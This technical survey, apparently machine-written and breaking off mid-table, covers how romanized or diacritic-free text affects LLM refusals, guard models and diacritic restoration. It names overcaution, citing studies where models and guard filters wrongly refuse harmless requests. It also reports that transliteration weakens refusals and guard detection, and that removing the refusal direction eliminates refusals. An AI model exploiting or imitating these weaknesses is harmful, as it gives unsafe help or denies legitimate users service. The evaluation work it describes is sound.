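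| **Average** | **47.0% → 63.4%** | **78.3% → 68.0%** | **35.8% → 34.0%** |

Romanization made every model worse at labelling prompts and at responding to them, although Gemma 4 changed little. Mixing in words from other languages did much less damage, lowering the share of appropriate responses by 1.3 points on average.

The 47.0% figure for Bangla script may overstate how often the models missed harmful prompts. Kabir and colleagues derived the labels from the categories of the original datasets and did not review each prompt. For example, their rules count every prompt in one dataset's mental-health category as harmful, so a model that called some of them safe may have been right. Mislabeling cannot explain the 16.4-point rise, because both versions of a prompt had the same label. Errors in the romanized text could explain some of the rise, since nobody checked that text by hand.

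A model that labels a request as safe may still refuse to help with it. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled more than half of the romanized unsafe prompts as safe but responded appropriately to 80.1% of them. The labelling test is therefore a poor guide to how often a chatbot will give a harmful answer.

Romanizing harmful and severe prompts did not raise average compliance, but individual models changed in opposite directions. Four models complied more often, by 5.3 points on average. Command A+ and TigerLLM complied much less often, probably because they did not understand the text. For offensive prompts, which called for a useful answer, romanization also reduced these two models' rates of appropriate answers from 71.0% to 25.2% and from 75.8% to 32.8%, respectively.

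Command A+ responded inappropriately to about 31% of romanized harmful and severe prompts but complied with only 17.8%. At least 13% of its responses were therefore inappropriate even though the model did not comply, as one would expect if it had misread the question.

The compliance figures are also the least reliable in the table. The two judges agreed in only 48.2% of cases on whether a model had complied, compared with 81.9% on whether its response was appropriate. One judge sometimes recorded that a model had complied but rated the amount of help it gave as zero. By the final ratings, between 5% and 22% of responses to harmful and severe prompts gave material or direct help, depending on the model and written form. The drop of about ten points in appropriate responses is better evidence than the compliance figures that romanization weakens safety behaviour.

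### Guard models in both scripts

Kabir and colleagues also tested three guard models on the same prompts. A guard model can miss harmful prompts or flag harmless ones, so judging it requires both error rates.

| Guard model | Unsafe prompts missed, Bangla → Latin script | Safe prompts flagged, Bangla → Latin script |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% → 51.8% | 1.0% → 19.8% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 32.7% → 60.4% | 2.3% → 5.6% |
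| IndicGuard | 30.3% → 62.9% | 10.6% → 4.7% |

PolyGuard and IndicGuard missed roughly twice as many unsafe prompts when the text was in Latin letters instead of Bangla script. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer, but it was no better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones, because it also flagged many more safe prompts. It flagged 42.7% of unsafe prompts and 1.0% of safe ones in Bangla script, compared with 48.2% and 19.8% in Latin script. The difference between the two rates fell from 41.7 to 28.4 points.

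Which guard looks better depends on the script. The researchers calculated how often the six chat models would have complied with harmful and severe prompts if a guard had screened the prompts first. In Bangla script, the average compliance rate was 16.5% with IndicGuard and 27.5% with Llama Guard 3. In Latin script, it was 22.6% with IndicGuard and 19.3% with Llama Guard 3. An operator who looked only at the romanized attacks would choose Llama Guard 3, which also blocks one in five safe romanized requests.

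### A classifier that learned one script

The second premise is that safety training teaches a model to respond to meaning rather than spelling. Kabir and colleagues tested a similar idea by training their own classifier. They started from MuRIL, a 2021 model for Indian languages that had already been trained on pairs of native-script and transliterated text, and trained separate versions on different written forms. The scores are macro-F1.

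| Training prompts | Score on Bangla script | Score on Latin script |
|---|---|---|
| Bangla script only | 87.2 | 39.4 |
| Latin script only | 44.7 | 80.2 |
| Bangla, Latin and mixed | 87.8 | 84.4 |

The classifier's safety training in one script helped little in the other, even though the prompts had the same meanings. A large chat model has seen far more romanized text than this 237-million-parameter classifier, so its refusals may carry over better. But the result shows that safety training can depend on a prompt's script rather than its meaning, even in a model that has learned to connect the two scripts.

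The classifier trained on all three forms missed at most 1.0% of unsafe prompts in any form. The best chat model scored only 43.9 on Bangla script and 41.6 on romanized text. The comparison favors the classifier, which had learned the researchers' four labels from 7,172 prompts from the same sources. The chat models received only the names of the labels and had to guess the boundary between "harmful" and "severe".

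The safe prompts were also unusually easy. Of the 698 in the test set, 576 were customer-service questions that the researchers had made from product complaints using fixed templates. The training data included other questions from the same templates, and the classifier labelled all 576 correctly in every form.

All of its false alarms must therefore have come from the other 122 safe prompts. Judging from the published scores, it flagged about 17 of them in Bangla script and 24 in Latin script, or 14% and 20%. Out of all 698 safe prompts, the rates are only about 2% and 3%. Many harmless questions from real users resemble harmful ones more closely than a complaint about a broken product does, so the higher rates are probably a better guide to everyday use.

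### What replaces a refusal

When a model fails to refuse a harmful request, it may have translated the request, answered a different question or written nonsense instead of giving dangerous help. Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed and colleagues found in *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi* (2024) that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet refused fewer harmful requests in romanized Arabic, but misread requests more often than they gave unsafe answers.

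*Recoverable but Unused* reports the same pattern for newer models. An independent judge found specific, usable harmful content in 1.0% of 12,000 responses, and in at most 4.5% for any combination of model and rewritten form. When rewriting a request stopped a model from refusing it, the model mostly produced off-topic text instead.

Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, made this distinction part of their scoring. They tested models in English and seven African languages, including Yorùbá, and sorted responses to harmful prompts into refusals, harmful answers and "deflections". A deflection doesn't refuse the request or carry it out, usually because the model has misunderstood it. The averages below cover 16 models and six of the African languages.

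| Response to harmful prompts | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 78.1% | 62.7% |
| Harmful answer | 15.8% | 17.2% |
| Deflection | 6.1% | 20.1% |

Refusals fell by 15.4 points, but harmful answers rose by only 1.4. Counting every non-refusal as a successful attack would have shown the attack success rate rising from 21.9% to 37.3%. These figures compare languages rather than spellings, but tests of romanized text have the same measurement problem.

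Deflections are poor protection because they can disappear as models improve. On one set of Amharic prompts, Grok-3 deflected 50.2% and answered 13.1% harmfully, while the newer Grok-4.3 deflected 27.4% and answered 18.4% harmfully. In most other cases, the newer model in a family gave fewer deflections and fewer harmful answers, so better understanding does not have to make a model less safe.

The split between harmful answers and deflections is uncertain. Akinode and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge, and its labels matched the majority label of three native speakers on only 60.6% of the Yorùbá responses they checked. Those responses came from five models, and the native speakers labeled 34.4% of them as harmful answers and 38.8% as deflections. The 1.0% figure from *Recoverable but Unused* may therefore not hold for other prompts, models and languages.

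### Romanization and the original script

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, compared the effects of romanization across languages with different scripts. They translated 385 harmful prompts into 17 languages and then converted the translations to another script. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, all from 2024. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that a model did not refuse.

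| Language | Usual script | Model | Plain translation | After "transliteration" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Devanagari | Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 99% |
| Korean | Hangul | Aya Expanse 8B | 14% | 98% |
| Scottish Gaelic | Latin | Qwen2.5 7B | 90% | 0% |
| Yorùbá | Latin | Qwen2.5 7B | 75% | 0% |

Ifebi and colleagues conclude that romanization nearly eliminates refusals in languages with non-Latin scripts, while responses in languages already written in Latin script become safer. Russian is normally written in Cyrillic but does not fit this pattern. Qwen2.5's rate for romanized Russian was 48 points below its English baseline.

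The high rates also call for caution because the researchers counted any coherent response that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. They translated the responses back into English and used a classifier called WildGuard to identify refusals, so a fluent answer to the wrong question would count as a success. The 99% rate for romanized Hindi therefore means that Llama 3.1 almost never refused, but it doesn't show that the model gave harmful help. Small models are especially likely to misread romanized text, and the researchers leave open whether the pattern holds for larger ones.

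### What "transliterated" Yorùbá was

Yorùbá already uses Latin letters, so converting it to Latin script should leave it unchanged or remove its diacritics. If the conversion removed them, the experiment unintentionally tested how missing diacritics affect refusals. Ifebi and colleagues do not name the conversion tool or print a Yorùbá example. Their romanized Chinese example has no tone marks, which suggests the tool may have removed them from Yorùbá too.

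The results aren't explained by the tool leaving the Yorùbá text unchanged or only removing its marks. If the text had been unchanged, Qwen2.5 would have given the same answers as before, because it always chose the most probable token. Instead, the share of requests it didn't refuse fell from 75% to 0%. If the tool only removed marks, that change alone would have had to raise refusals from a quarter of the requests to all of them.

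The Scottish Gaelic result makes that explanation even less plausible. The language's only common diacritic is an accent on some long vowels, so removing it changes little of the text, yet the rate fell from 90% to 0%. An error in converting or scoring the text is a more likely cause.

The original Yorùbá text may not have had correct marks either, because Ifebi and colleagues used Google Translate for every language. Akinode and colleagues avoided Google Translate for Yorùbá because it does not reliably preserve the diacritics. They used a different translation model and had people correct its output. The zero for Yorùbá is therefore not evidence that missing marks make a model safer.

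### Harm that goes undetected and harm that does not trigger refusal

A model may fail to refuse a harmful request because it doesn't represent the request as harmful, or because it does but that information doesn't lead to a refusal. Ifebi and colleagues tried to distinguish these failures by examining models' internal vectors.

They trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's vectors whether the request was harmful. They measured its accuracy with the AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

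To measure refusal, they compared two average vectors, as Gurgurov and colleagues did for script. Their direction *r*, which has a length of 1, points from the average for English requests that the model answered to the average for those it refused. In their simplified account, the model refuses when a request's vector *h* points far enough in this direction:

*r* · *h* > *τ*

Here *τ* is the threshold. Suppose the harmful content of a request adds a component of length 10 to its vector. If that component is at 40° to *r*, it adds 10 × cos 40° ≈ 7.7 to the refusal score. At 85°, it adds about 0.9. A probe could detect the harm equally well in both cases, but the second request might not reach the threshold.

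For languages with medium amounts of training data, such as Hindi and Turkish, the probe's AUC was generally 0.85 or higher, even though the models often failed to refuse. This fits the explanation that the model detects harm but does not act on it. For Yorùbá and Zulu, the AUC approached 0.5 in the later layers, which suggests the models had largely lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

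Ifebi and colleagues argue that romanization causes the earlier failure, in which the model does not represent the harm at all. Their published probe results do not test this, because they come from plain translations rather than romanized text. As with the logit lens, a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information.

Other work puts more weight on the later failure. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reaches this conclusion, although it too counts irrelevant and garbled replies as non-refusals. For romanized text, the results of *Recoverable but Unused* also point to the later failure, since the models could recover the meaning of requests they did not engage with.

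As a causal test, *Recoverable but Unused* used native-script text to find the refusal direction in three Gemma models, then removed it. This eliminated 45% to 100% of the models' refusals of Arabizi requests they could read, while removing a random direction eliminated none. When these models do refuse romanized requests, they therefore seem to rely on much the same mechanism as in the native script.

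This partly supports the second premise. The mechanism for refusing can be shared between scripts, but a romanized request may not activate it strongly enough. A model that cannot read the text also cannot detect the harm in it, as may have happened with Command A+ and romanized Bangla. Which failure is more common probably depends on how well a model reads the particular written form.

### A benchmark in which romanization lowers attack success

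Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicJR*, appear to have found the opposite effect. They tested 12 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, in 12 South Asian languages. The average success rate of attacks was 75.5% in native scripts, 48.8% in a mixture of scripts and 41.6% in Latin letters.

The tasks in this comparison were harmless. They consisted of ordinary Wikipedia passages surrounded by instructions typical of attacks, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. An attack counted as successful if the model agreed to carry out the task, so a lower success rate may mean that models refused more requests they should have accepted.

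The reply format also affected the result. Models had to answer in a short structured text stating whether they would refuse, comply or abstain, and the scoring program counted badly formatted replies as "abstain". A model that misread a romanized passage or broke the format would lower the attack success rate without having recognized any danger.

The required format caused many refusals. GPT-4o refused 65.4% of plain harmless tasks when it had to choose a decision, but none when it could answer freely. With free answers, attack success was above 93% for every model, which is desirable because the tasks were harmless. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri compared scripts only in the structured format, so their results do not show whether romanization would matter in an ordinary conversation.

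Human reviewers of 600 responses found wrongful refusals but no unsafe content. Some replies claimed that the user had provided no text when the user had. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri open with a harmful request in Odia that several models answered when it was written in Odia script but often refused when it was written in Latin letters. This is only one example, and their comparison of scripts did not include harmful requests.

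The results of *BanglaShield* and *IndicJR* are compatible. Models gave fewer appropriate responses to romanized unsafe prompts in *BanglaShield* and carried out fewer romanized harmless tasks in *IndicJR*. Poor understanding of romanized text could cause both.

### Harmless requests that models refuse

Wrongful refusals affect people who are writing as they usually do and aren't trying to get around a safety filter. The clearest measurement of this effect is Llama Guard 3's rise in false alarms from 1.0% to 19.8%, because it compares the same safe prompts in both scripts. When labelling prompts, none of the six chat models in that study flagged more than 4.3% of the safe ones in any form, but most of the safe prompts were the easy product complaints.

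Informal spelling can cause the same problem. *BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) presents a safety filter for six forms of Bangla, including romanized text, misspellings and regional dialects. The filter caught 88.5% of unsafe prompts, but its main weakness was refusing harmless prompts with misspellings or dialect words. The dialect prompts came from a different source and had different content, so only the misspelled prompts show the effect of spelling.

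Hassan and Hossain report that the guard cut the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 from at least 93.8% to 6.3%. The starting rate is hard to believe, because Akinode and colleagues found that the same model refused 79.9% of harmful prompts in African languages and answered only 7.5% harmfully. The difference probably comes from the scoring. Hassan and Hossain counted an attack as successful whenever a program found no typical refusal phrase in the reply, so a refusal in unexpected words would count as a success.

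*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) found that models refused harmless prompts more often in Indic languages than in English in all 20 comparisons. In English, each model refused between 1.5% and 2.8% of the harmless prompts. For harmful prompts, only ten comparisons showed a clear difference in refusal rates, and the differences were not all in the same direction.

Akinode and colleagues found no such pattern in Yorùbá. They used 100 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a request for help getting an edge in online exams.

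| Model | English: answered, refused, deflected | Yorùbá: answered, refused, deflected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16%, 72%, 12% | 17%, 59%, 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38%, 46%, 16% | 29%, 32%, 39% |
| Grok-4.3 | 41%, 52%, 7% | 37%, 41%, 22% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 41%, 48%, 11% | 26%, 35%, 39% |

All four models refused fewer harmless requests in Yorùbá, but three of them also answered fewer, sometimes giving irrelevant replies instead. Neither study changed the spelling within a language, so the results cannot show whether leaving out diacritics in Yorùbá would lead to more refusals.

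### Missing marks and different encodings

No published safety test appears to have changed only the diacritics or only the Unicode encoding of the same requests. The closest evidence on diacritics comes from Vietnamese hate-speech classifiers, which detect hate speech less well when the marks are missing, but these classifiers do not answer or refuse requests. *TukaBench* varies the language but not the spelling. *BanglaShield* converted all its Bangla-script prompts to NFC before testing, so it could not reveal an effect of encoding.

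The effect of missing diacritics is hard to predict. A model may read Yorùbá well without them, but its safety training may have used mostly carefully written text. The model could then miss a harmful request or treat a harmless one as dangerous.

A difference in Unicode encoding cannot affect the refusals of a chat model whose tokenizer applies NFC, but it could affect a separate guard model that doesn't normalize its input. The two models would then process different versions of the same request.

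A useful test would give each model the same harmful and harmless requests with correct marks, without marks, and in both NFC and NFD. Native speakers would check that the unmarked requests still had a clear meaning and would sort the replies into refusals, relevant answers and misunderstandings. No such results exist for the strongest models of late 2026, and no paired test appears to have compared their refusals in native and romanized script.

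## Repairing the input or training for variation

A developer who wants a system to handle *ojo* as well as *ọjọ́* has four options, which fix different problems: normalizing the text, restoring the missing marks, training the model on both spellings, or having the system ask users what they meant.

| Repair | What it can recover | What it cannot recover |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent normalization | One encoding for equivalent text | Missing marks |
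| Diacritic restoration | Marks that the context makes predictable | The writer's meaning when several readings fit the context |
| Training on several written forms | Accuracy lost because a spelling is unfamiliar | Information that the text no longer contains |
| Asking the user | The intended meaning | Anything, if the user doesn't reply |

NFC takes little compute and seldom does harm, so it makes sense for developers to apply it to the training data, the user's message and the input of any guard model, whatever else they do. But it relies on the text using code points as Unicode defines them. Babalola, Ankeli and Ntohsi (2026), in *Tone Generation in an Unsupported Language*, worked with a corpus of Limbum, a tone language of Cameroon, that often used them differently. Most of the text relied on an old font that displayed certain accented letters as Limbum letters and marks. The code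 for *á* stood for the vowel *ɛ*, and *è* after a vowel stood for a low tone. NFC cannot detect this, because *á* and *è* are valid letters, so the researchers had to convert the text with a table made for that font.

Developers also use "normalization" for other changes to text. *VietNormalizer* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that prepares Vietnamese text for speech synthesis by applying NFC, deleting emoji and spelling out numbers and dates. The program does not restore missing diacritics.

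### Restoration as sequence prediction

A restoration program receives unmarked text *u* and looks for the marked text *m* that is most probable given *u*:

best *m* = argmax P(*m* | *u*)

Some programs generate the marked text piece by piece, as a chatbot would. Each prediction depends on the input and on what the program has written so far:

P(*m* | *u*) = P(*m*₁ | *u*) × P(*m*₂ | *m*₁, *u*) × P(*m*₃ | *m*₁, *m*₂, *u*) × …

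This method does not force the program to keep the original letters, so the program can skip a word, replace one or add a sentence.

Other programs copy each letter and predict only a label for it. For *ojo*, the labels "dot", "no mark" and "dot with high tone" produce *ọjọ́*. Olaverse's *diactag-1.0*, a 2026 model for ten languages, works this way. Because it copies the letters, it cannot introduce a wrong one, but it also cannot correct a typing error. It can still combine labels into a word that doesn't exist. An optional dictionary check cut these errors by 27% but raised the error rate for Yorùbá by 15%, because the dictionary lacked many rare words and the check replaced them even when they were correct.

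A program can also restore diacritics by choosing between whole words. In *Hebrew Diacritics Restoration using Visual Representation*, Elboher and Pinter (2025) had a model compare pictures of possible pointed spellings with the context. It chose the right spelling for 92.68% of words when that spelling was always one of two candidates, but for only 87.87% when the system had to find the candidates itself.

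A recording can supply evidence that the text lacks. *Constrained CTC Decoding for Efficient Diacritic Restoration* (2026) describes an Arabic system that generates every marking the written letters allow, then uses a speech recognizer to choose only among those. Recordings can also help in training. In *ReNikud*, a Hebrew model first learned pronunciation from parliamentary recordings. After training on 1,000 pointed sentences, it got 23.6% of words wrong, compared with 37.4% for a similar model without the recordings. With 10,000 sentences, the error rates were 13.4% and 15.7%.

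### Word and diacritic error rates

As in speech recognition, the word error rate (WER) divides the wrong (*S*), missing (*D*) and extra (*I*) words by the number of words in the correct text (*N*):

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

The diacritic error rate (DER) counts letters. In the definition that Gali and Muhammad use in *Yo-ByT5*, it is:

DER = marked letters that received the wrong marks / all marked letters in the correct text

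Suppose the correct text is *òjò ń rọ̀* "rain is falling" and the program writes *ọjọ́ ń rọ̀*, with "day" instead of "rain". One word in three is wrong, so the WER is 33%. Four letters in the correct text have marks and the program got two of them wrong, so the DER is 50%. If the program adds marks to letters that should have none, such as the letters of *ojo* "coward", the WER counts the error but this DER does not.

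Other developers define the DER differently. Olaverse appears to divide by all characters, since it describes Hausa text with no marks restored as 97.6% correct. Its DER of 8.4% for Yorùbá is therefore not comparable with a figure based only on marked letters.

Scoring can also count differences in encoding as errors. To prevent this, the evaluation of nrl-ai's *vn-diacritic-vit5-base*, a Vietnamese restoration model, first converts both texts to NFC. Gali and Muhammad found that 3.56% of the dots below letters in their Yorùbá test set had non-standard code points, and corrected them before scoring.

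### Yorùbá restoration

Most recent tests use a benchmark of 3,330 sentences that *YAD* (Olawole, Alabi and colleagues, 2024) made from half of the MENYO-20k test data. The researchers removed all marks from 60% of the sentences and only the tone marks from the rest. In about half of that second group, they also deleted a word or swapped two. A program that only adds marks cannot fully repair those sentences, so a fair test of restoration needs the version with all marks removed and no other changes.

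Gali and Muhammad released Yo-ByT5 in October 2026. They trained ByT5-small, a byte-level model, on 46,313 Yorùbá sentences, 78% of them from a Bible translation. On YAD, they compared it with five public Yorùbá models and gpt-oss:120b, a general language model with about 120 billion parameters. The last column shows the share of each model's errors that involved replacing, dropping or adding a word.

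| Model | Parameters | WER | DER | Errors that altered the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yo-ByT5 | 300 million | 14.86% | 10.14% | 0.84% |
| mT5-base, trained for restoration | 582 million | 14.47% | 10.28% | 26.42% |
| gpt-oss:120b | 120 billion | 36.78% | 28.42% | 22.91% |
| An earlier ByT5-small model | 300 million | 44.98% | 40.86% | 59.79% |

Yo-ByT5 and mT5-base are about equally accurate, but their mistakes differ. Multiplying the WER by the last column suggests that Yo-ByT5 altered about one word in 800, mT5-base one in 26 and gpt-oss:120b one in 12. Yo-ByT5's low rate must come from its training rather than from reading bytes, because the earlier ByT5-small model has the same design and altered far more words.

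The comparison is a weak test of general language models because it includes only one, which Gali and Muhammad ran once, with a single prompt containing one example.

Toyin, Magdy and Aldarmaki reported a more favourable result in *Are LLMs Good Text Diacritizers?* (LREC 2026). They compared 12 language models with 4 specialized restoration systems on MultiDiac, a new set of Arabic and Yorùbá texts with different kinds of ambiguity. Many of the language models did better than the specialized systems in both languages without extra training, but smaller language models invented text that was not in the input. The researchers then trained four small open models on a few Yorùbá examples and found that this can improve accuracy and reduce invented text.

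The two studies can both be right, because specialized systems vary as much as general ones. Even gpt-oss:120b had a lower DER than two of the six specialized models in Gali and Muhammad's test. *Automatic Diacritization Models for a High-Population Low-Resource African Language (Yorùbá)* (Ayoola and Olukanmi, 2026) reports a similar spread among stronger language models on YAD. The WER was 18.34% for mT5-base, 18.96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 38.05% for GPT-5.2. No comparable results appear to exist for the strongest models of late 2026.

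The score for mT5-base also depends heavily on how errors are counted. Ayoola and Olukanmi report a DER of 43.37% for the same public model and benchmark, more than four times the figure in the table. Gali and Muhammad matched up the words before comparing letters. Without that step, one extra letter can make every later letter in the sentence count as wrong, which probably explains the higher figure.

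The choice of training text also affects accuracy. A model that Olawole and colleagues trained only on the Bible scored 88.1 BLEU on Bible verses but 57.2 on YAD. Adding YAD's own training sentences and a larger religious collection raised the YAD score to 78.7. Olaverse found that 89% of the Yorùbá sentences it had collected, mostly from the web and Wikipedia, had too few marks. It therefore used all 1.9 million sentences to teach its model the language, but only the well-marked ones, about 205,000, to teach it the marks.

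### Vietnamese, Hebrew and Arabic restoration

Diacritic restoration is much more accurate for Vietnamese than for Yorùbá. Olaverse reports a WER of 5.0% for Vietnamese and 19.0% for Yorùbá, each on 1,000 sentences. On a smaller sample, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) did better than Olaverse's model in Vietnamese, with a DER of 1.07% against 1.66%, but its DER in Yorùbá was twice that of Olaverse's model. Gorman and Pinter cite a much worse Vietnamese figure, a WER above 40% from a 2018 paper. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 97.32% word accuracy that Pham and colleagues reported a year earlier, and it is a poor indication of how accurate current programs are.

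For Hebrew, Elboher and Pinter compared several programs on about 20,000 words of modern text.

| Method | Words pointed correctly |
|---|---|
| Dicta, which also uses dictionaries and hand-written rules | 95.83% |
| MenakBERT | 94.12% |
| Nakdimon | 89.75% |
| Most frequent spelling of each word, ignoring context | 84.87% |

The lookup table in the last row gets about 85% of the words right, so a program with an accuracy in the eighties may be using little context. Dicta-LM's 86.86%, from a different set of sentences, is therefore less impressive than it seems, although most general models do far worse. Shmidman and colleagues had rewarded their model for correct niqqud during training. Even their smallest version, with 1.7 billion parameters, added the correct niqqud to 52.76% of words, compared with 4.73% for Qwen3-14B.

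*ReNikud* includes a test in which models give the pronunciation of unpointed Hebrew instead of writing niqqud. On words with several readings, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 5.9% wrong, Claude Fable 5 8.9%, Claude Opus 4.8 12.8% and GPT-5.5 22.2%. Gemini helped write the test sentences, which may have favoured it.

*Advancing Arabic Diacritization*, by Mohamed and Mubarak, reports a word error rate of 2.70% on WikiNews-2024, a news benchmark that accepts more than one correct way to add diacritics to a text. The software that Inoue and colleagues used got 11.1% of words wrong, but on a different test and by a different standard.

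### From words to whole sentences

A low word error rate can still leave most sentences with a mistake. If a program gets each word right with probability *p* and its errors are independent, it gets all *n* words of a sentence right with probability *p*ⁿ. At 90% word accuracy, the probability of getting a ten-word sentence entirely right is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

| Word accuracy | 5 words | 10 words | 20 words |
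|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 35% | 12% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Errors tend to cluster in difficult sentences, which leaves more sentences fully correct than if they were spread evenly. Olaverse's model still restored only 8.4% of Yorùbá sentences without a mistake, compared with 65% of Vietnamese sentences.

The risk of changing the wording also compounds with sentence length. Gpt-oss:120b kept the original letters in 53.4% of Yorùbá sentences shorter than 60 characters but in only 3.0% of those with 240 or more. If it alters one word in 12, it should leave about 42% of ten-word sentences and 3% of 40-word sentences intact, so length alone could explain most of the decline.

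A native speaker who checked Limbum translations for Babalola and colleagues found that only about one in five of the tone differences counted by the scoring program were real errors. If the same were true of a restoration program with 90% measured word accuracy, its real accuracy would be 98%, and it would get 82% of ten-word sentences entirely right. The share of real errors is probably higher in restoration than in translation, because the words are fixed and fewer alternatives are correct.

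### When a wrong mark is worse than none

In Limbum, *làa* means "say" and *laa* means "cook". Babalola and colleagues tested how well a program could choose between such pairs when all the letters were correct. For words whose tone depends on context, it chose correctly 91.3% of the time, and 91.7% when also given an English translation. They conclude that the written context does not contain all the information about tone. The program may also have missed some clues in the context because it was trained on only about 7,000 sentences.

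When the context fits two readings, a restoration program usually still has to choose one. Olaverse's documentation uses *Co ay rat dam dang*, the Vietnamese sentence that can mean "she is very capable" or "she is very lustful". Its model restores the first meaning, which may well be the more likely one. But the restored sentence is no longer ambiguous, so a moderator who reads only that version has no reason to suspect that the writer may have meant an insult.

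Information theory makes the problem more precise. Let *U* be the unmarked text, *R* the restored text and *Y* the correct answer. If the program only adds marks, anyone can delete them again, so both texts contain the same information:

H(*Y* | *R*) = H(*Y* | *U*)

Restoration can therefore help a model only by giving it a more familiar spelling. It does harm when the model treats the program's guess as the writer's choice. Suppose the context makes "capable" 60% likely and "lustful" 40% likely. A model that reads the unmarked text and assigns exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 0.97 bits. If the program always restores "capable" and the model then considers that reading 99% certain, the average loss is:

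0.6 × (−log₂ 0.99) + 0.4 × (−log₂ 0.01) ≈ 2.67 bits

A restoration program can leave doubtful letters unmarked. Olaverse's model estimates its confidence in each character. With a threshold of 90%, it restored 97.1% of characters and flagged the rest, and its DER fell from 1.32% on all characters to 0.39% on those it restored. By these figures, the 2.9% it flagged contained about 70% of the errors. In Yorùbá, the flag has to stay visible because an unmarked vowel in otherwise marked text looks like it has a middle tone.

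### Asking the user

Only the writer can settle an ambiguity that the context leaves open. Questions cost time, though, and a chatbot that asked about every unmarked word would be useless. A sensible rule is to ask when:

probability of a wrong reading × cost of acting on it > cost of asking

A 10% doubt about a dose of medicine justifies asking the user, but the same doubt about a film recommendation probably doesn't. The system also has to check whether the possible readings lead to different answers, since the ambiguity matters only if they do.

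A clarifying question should offer meanings, such as "Do you mean crayfish or language?", instead of asking the user to choose between *edé* and *èdè*. Many Yorùbá speakers cannot reliably place tone marks, which may be why the user left them out.

### Repairing the text or training the model

The best evidence for varied training comes from named entity recognition, the task of finding people, places, organizations and dates in a text. In *Robust Yorùbá Named Entity Recognition through Simple Mixed Training*, Adebambo trained one copy of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model from 2019, on Yorùbá sentences with diacritics, and another on the same sentences plus a version of each without diacritics.

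| Training text | F1 on marked text | F1 on unmarked text |
|---|---|---|
| Marked only | 0.832 | 0.584 |
| Marked and unmarked | 0.854 | 0.842 |

Mixed training almost eliminated the loss and required no new labels. The unmarked text must have contained enough information for the task, so the first model's problem was unfamiliar spelling. The small gain on marked text is less certain, because the second model trained on twice as many examples and Adebambo reports only one run of each model. The developer also knew in advance what kind of damage to train for. *BanglaShield*'s classifier similarly did well in both scripts only after training on both.

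Training a model on varied input adds no step between the user and the model, so no restoration program can introduce errors. But it requires access to the model and suitable training data, and it does not teach the model to write diacritics.

Repairing the input is the better choice for a developer using a closed model that they cannot retrain. For example, converting romanized health messages to native script raised GPT-4o's triage score to its native-script level. *Exploring Large Language Models' Ability in Text Correction and Restoration* reports a smaller gain in detecting Vietnamese hate speech. The best macro-F1 rose from 66.66 on the original comments to 68.30 after Gemini 2.0 Flash corrected and restored them. The corrections went beyond missing diacritics, so restoring diacritics may account for only part of the improvement.

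Software that reads text aloud needs the marks, so they have to be restored when the input lacks them. When a model writes the text, it is better to train it to write the marks. Babalola and colleagues compared a model that translated English directly into marked Limbum with one that produced unmarked Limbum for a second program to restore. On words whose tone depends on context, the direct method got 88.1% of tones right and the two-step method 86.0%. The two-step method did worse partly because the second program had to work from imperfect translations.

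A developer who controls the model and needs only a label or an answer should therefore try training on varied text first. Restoring the diacritics is worth testing when the model can't be retrained, especially for Vietnamese, where restoration makes relatively few mistakes. For Yorùbá messages, a program that gets one word in seven wrong could easily do more harm than the missing marks.

### Keeping the original text

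Any automatic repair can be wrong, so the system should store the user's exact input and keep the repaired text as a separate copy. A reviewer can then check whether the restoration program caused a bad answer, and the system still has the original form of passwords, file names and quotations that even NFC might change.

To catch programs that rewrite the text, the system deletes the marks from both the input and the output and discards the repair if the results differ. When Olaverse applied this check to Claude Sonnet 4.5's restorations of Hausa, the DER fell from 35.09% to 1.78%. Without the check, the model did far worse than copying the input unchanged, which would have given 2.36%. Babalola and colleagues apply a similar check to each word, which keeps the repairs to the rest of the sentence when one word fails.

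The check must vary by language. In Vietnamese, it has to treat *đ* and *d* as the same letter. In Hebrew, it would reject some correct repairs, because traditional pointed spelling omits letters that ordinary spelling includes. The check also does not detect when a program replaces a mark that the user typed, often because they considered it necessary. Mohamed and Mubarak developed an Arabic model that preserves the marks users type.

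The model can receive both the user's original text and the restored version, with a note that software guessed the diacritics in the restored one. This should make the model less likely to treat a guess as fact, but no published experiment appears to have measured the benefit. Adebambo recommends telling users when a system has restored their text.

### A paired test for developers

A developer can check whether a system needs any of these repairs by testing it on the same items in different written forms.

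1. **Collect the items.** Take several hundred real requests from the intended users, with permission, and include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones if the test covers refusals.
2. **Write each item in every form.** Depending on the language, these might be correctly marked text, unmarked text, NFD and everyday romanization. Add the output of any restoration program as a further form.
3. **Have native speakers check the forms.** They confirm that people really type this way and that the meaning is still clear. Items that have become ambiguous go into a separate group, where the right response may be a question.
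4. **Run the system with the same instructions and settings.** Run one form twice, because some systems change their answers even when the input stays the same.
5. **Have native speakers judge the replies** without knowing which form produced them. For refusals, they should separate harmful answers from misunderstandings.
6. **Count changed decisions in both directions** and apply McNemar's test.

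McNemar's test checks whether the changes in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would explain. Here are invented results for 400 requests:

| | Unmarked: correct | Unmarked: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Marked: correct** | 310 | 42 | 352 |
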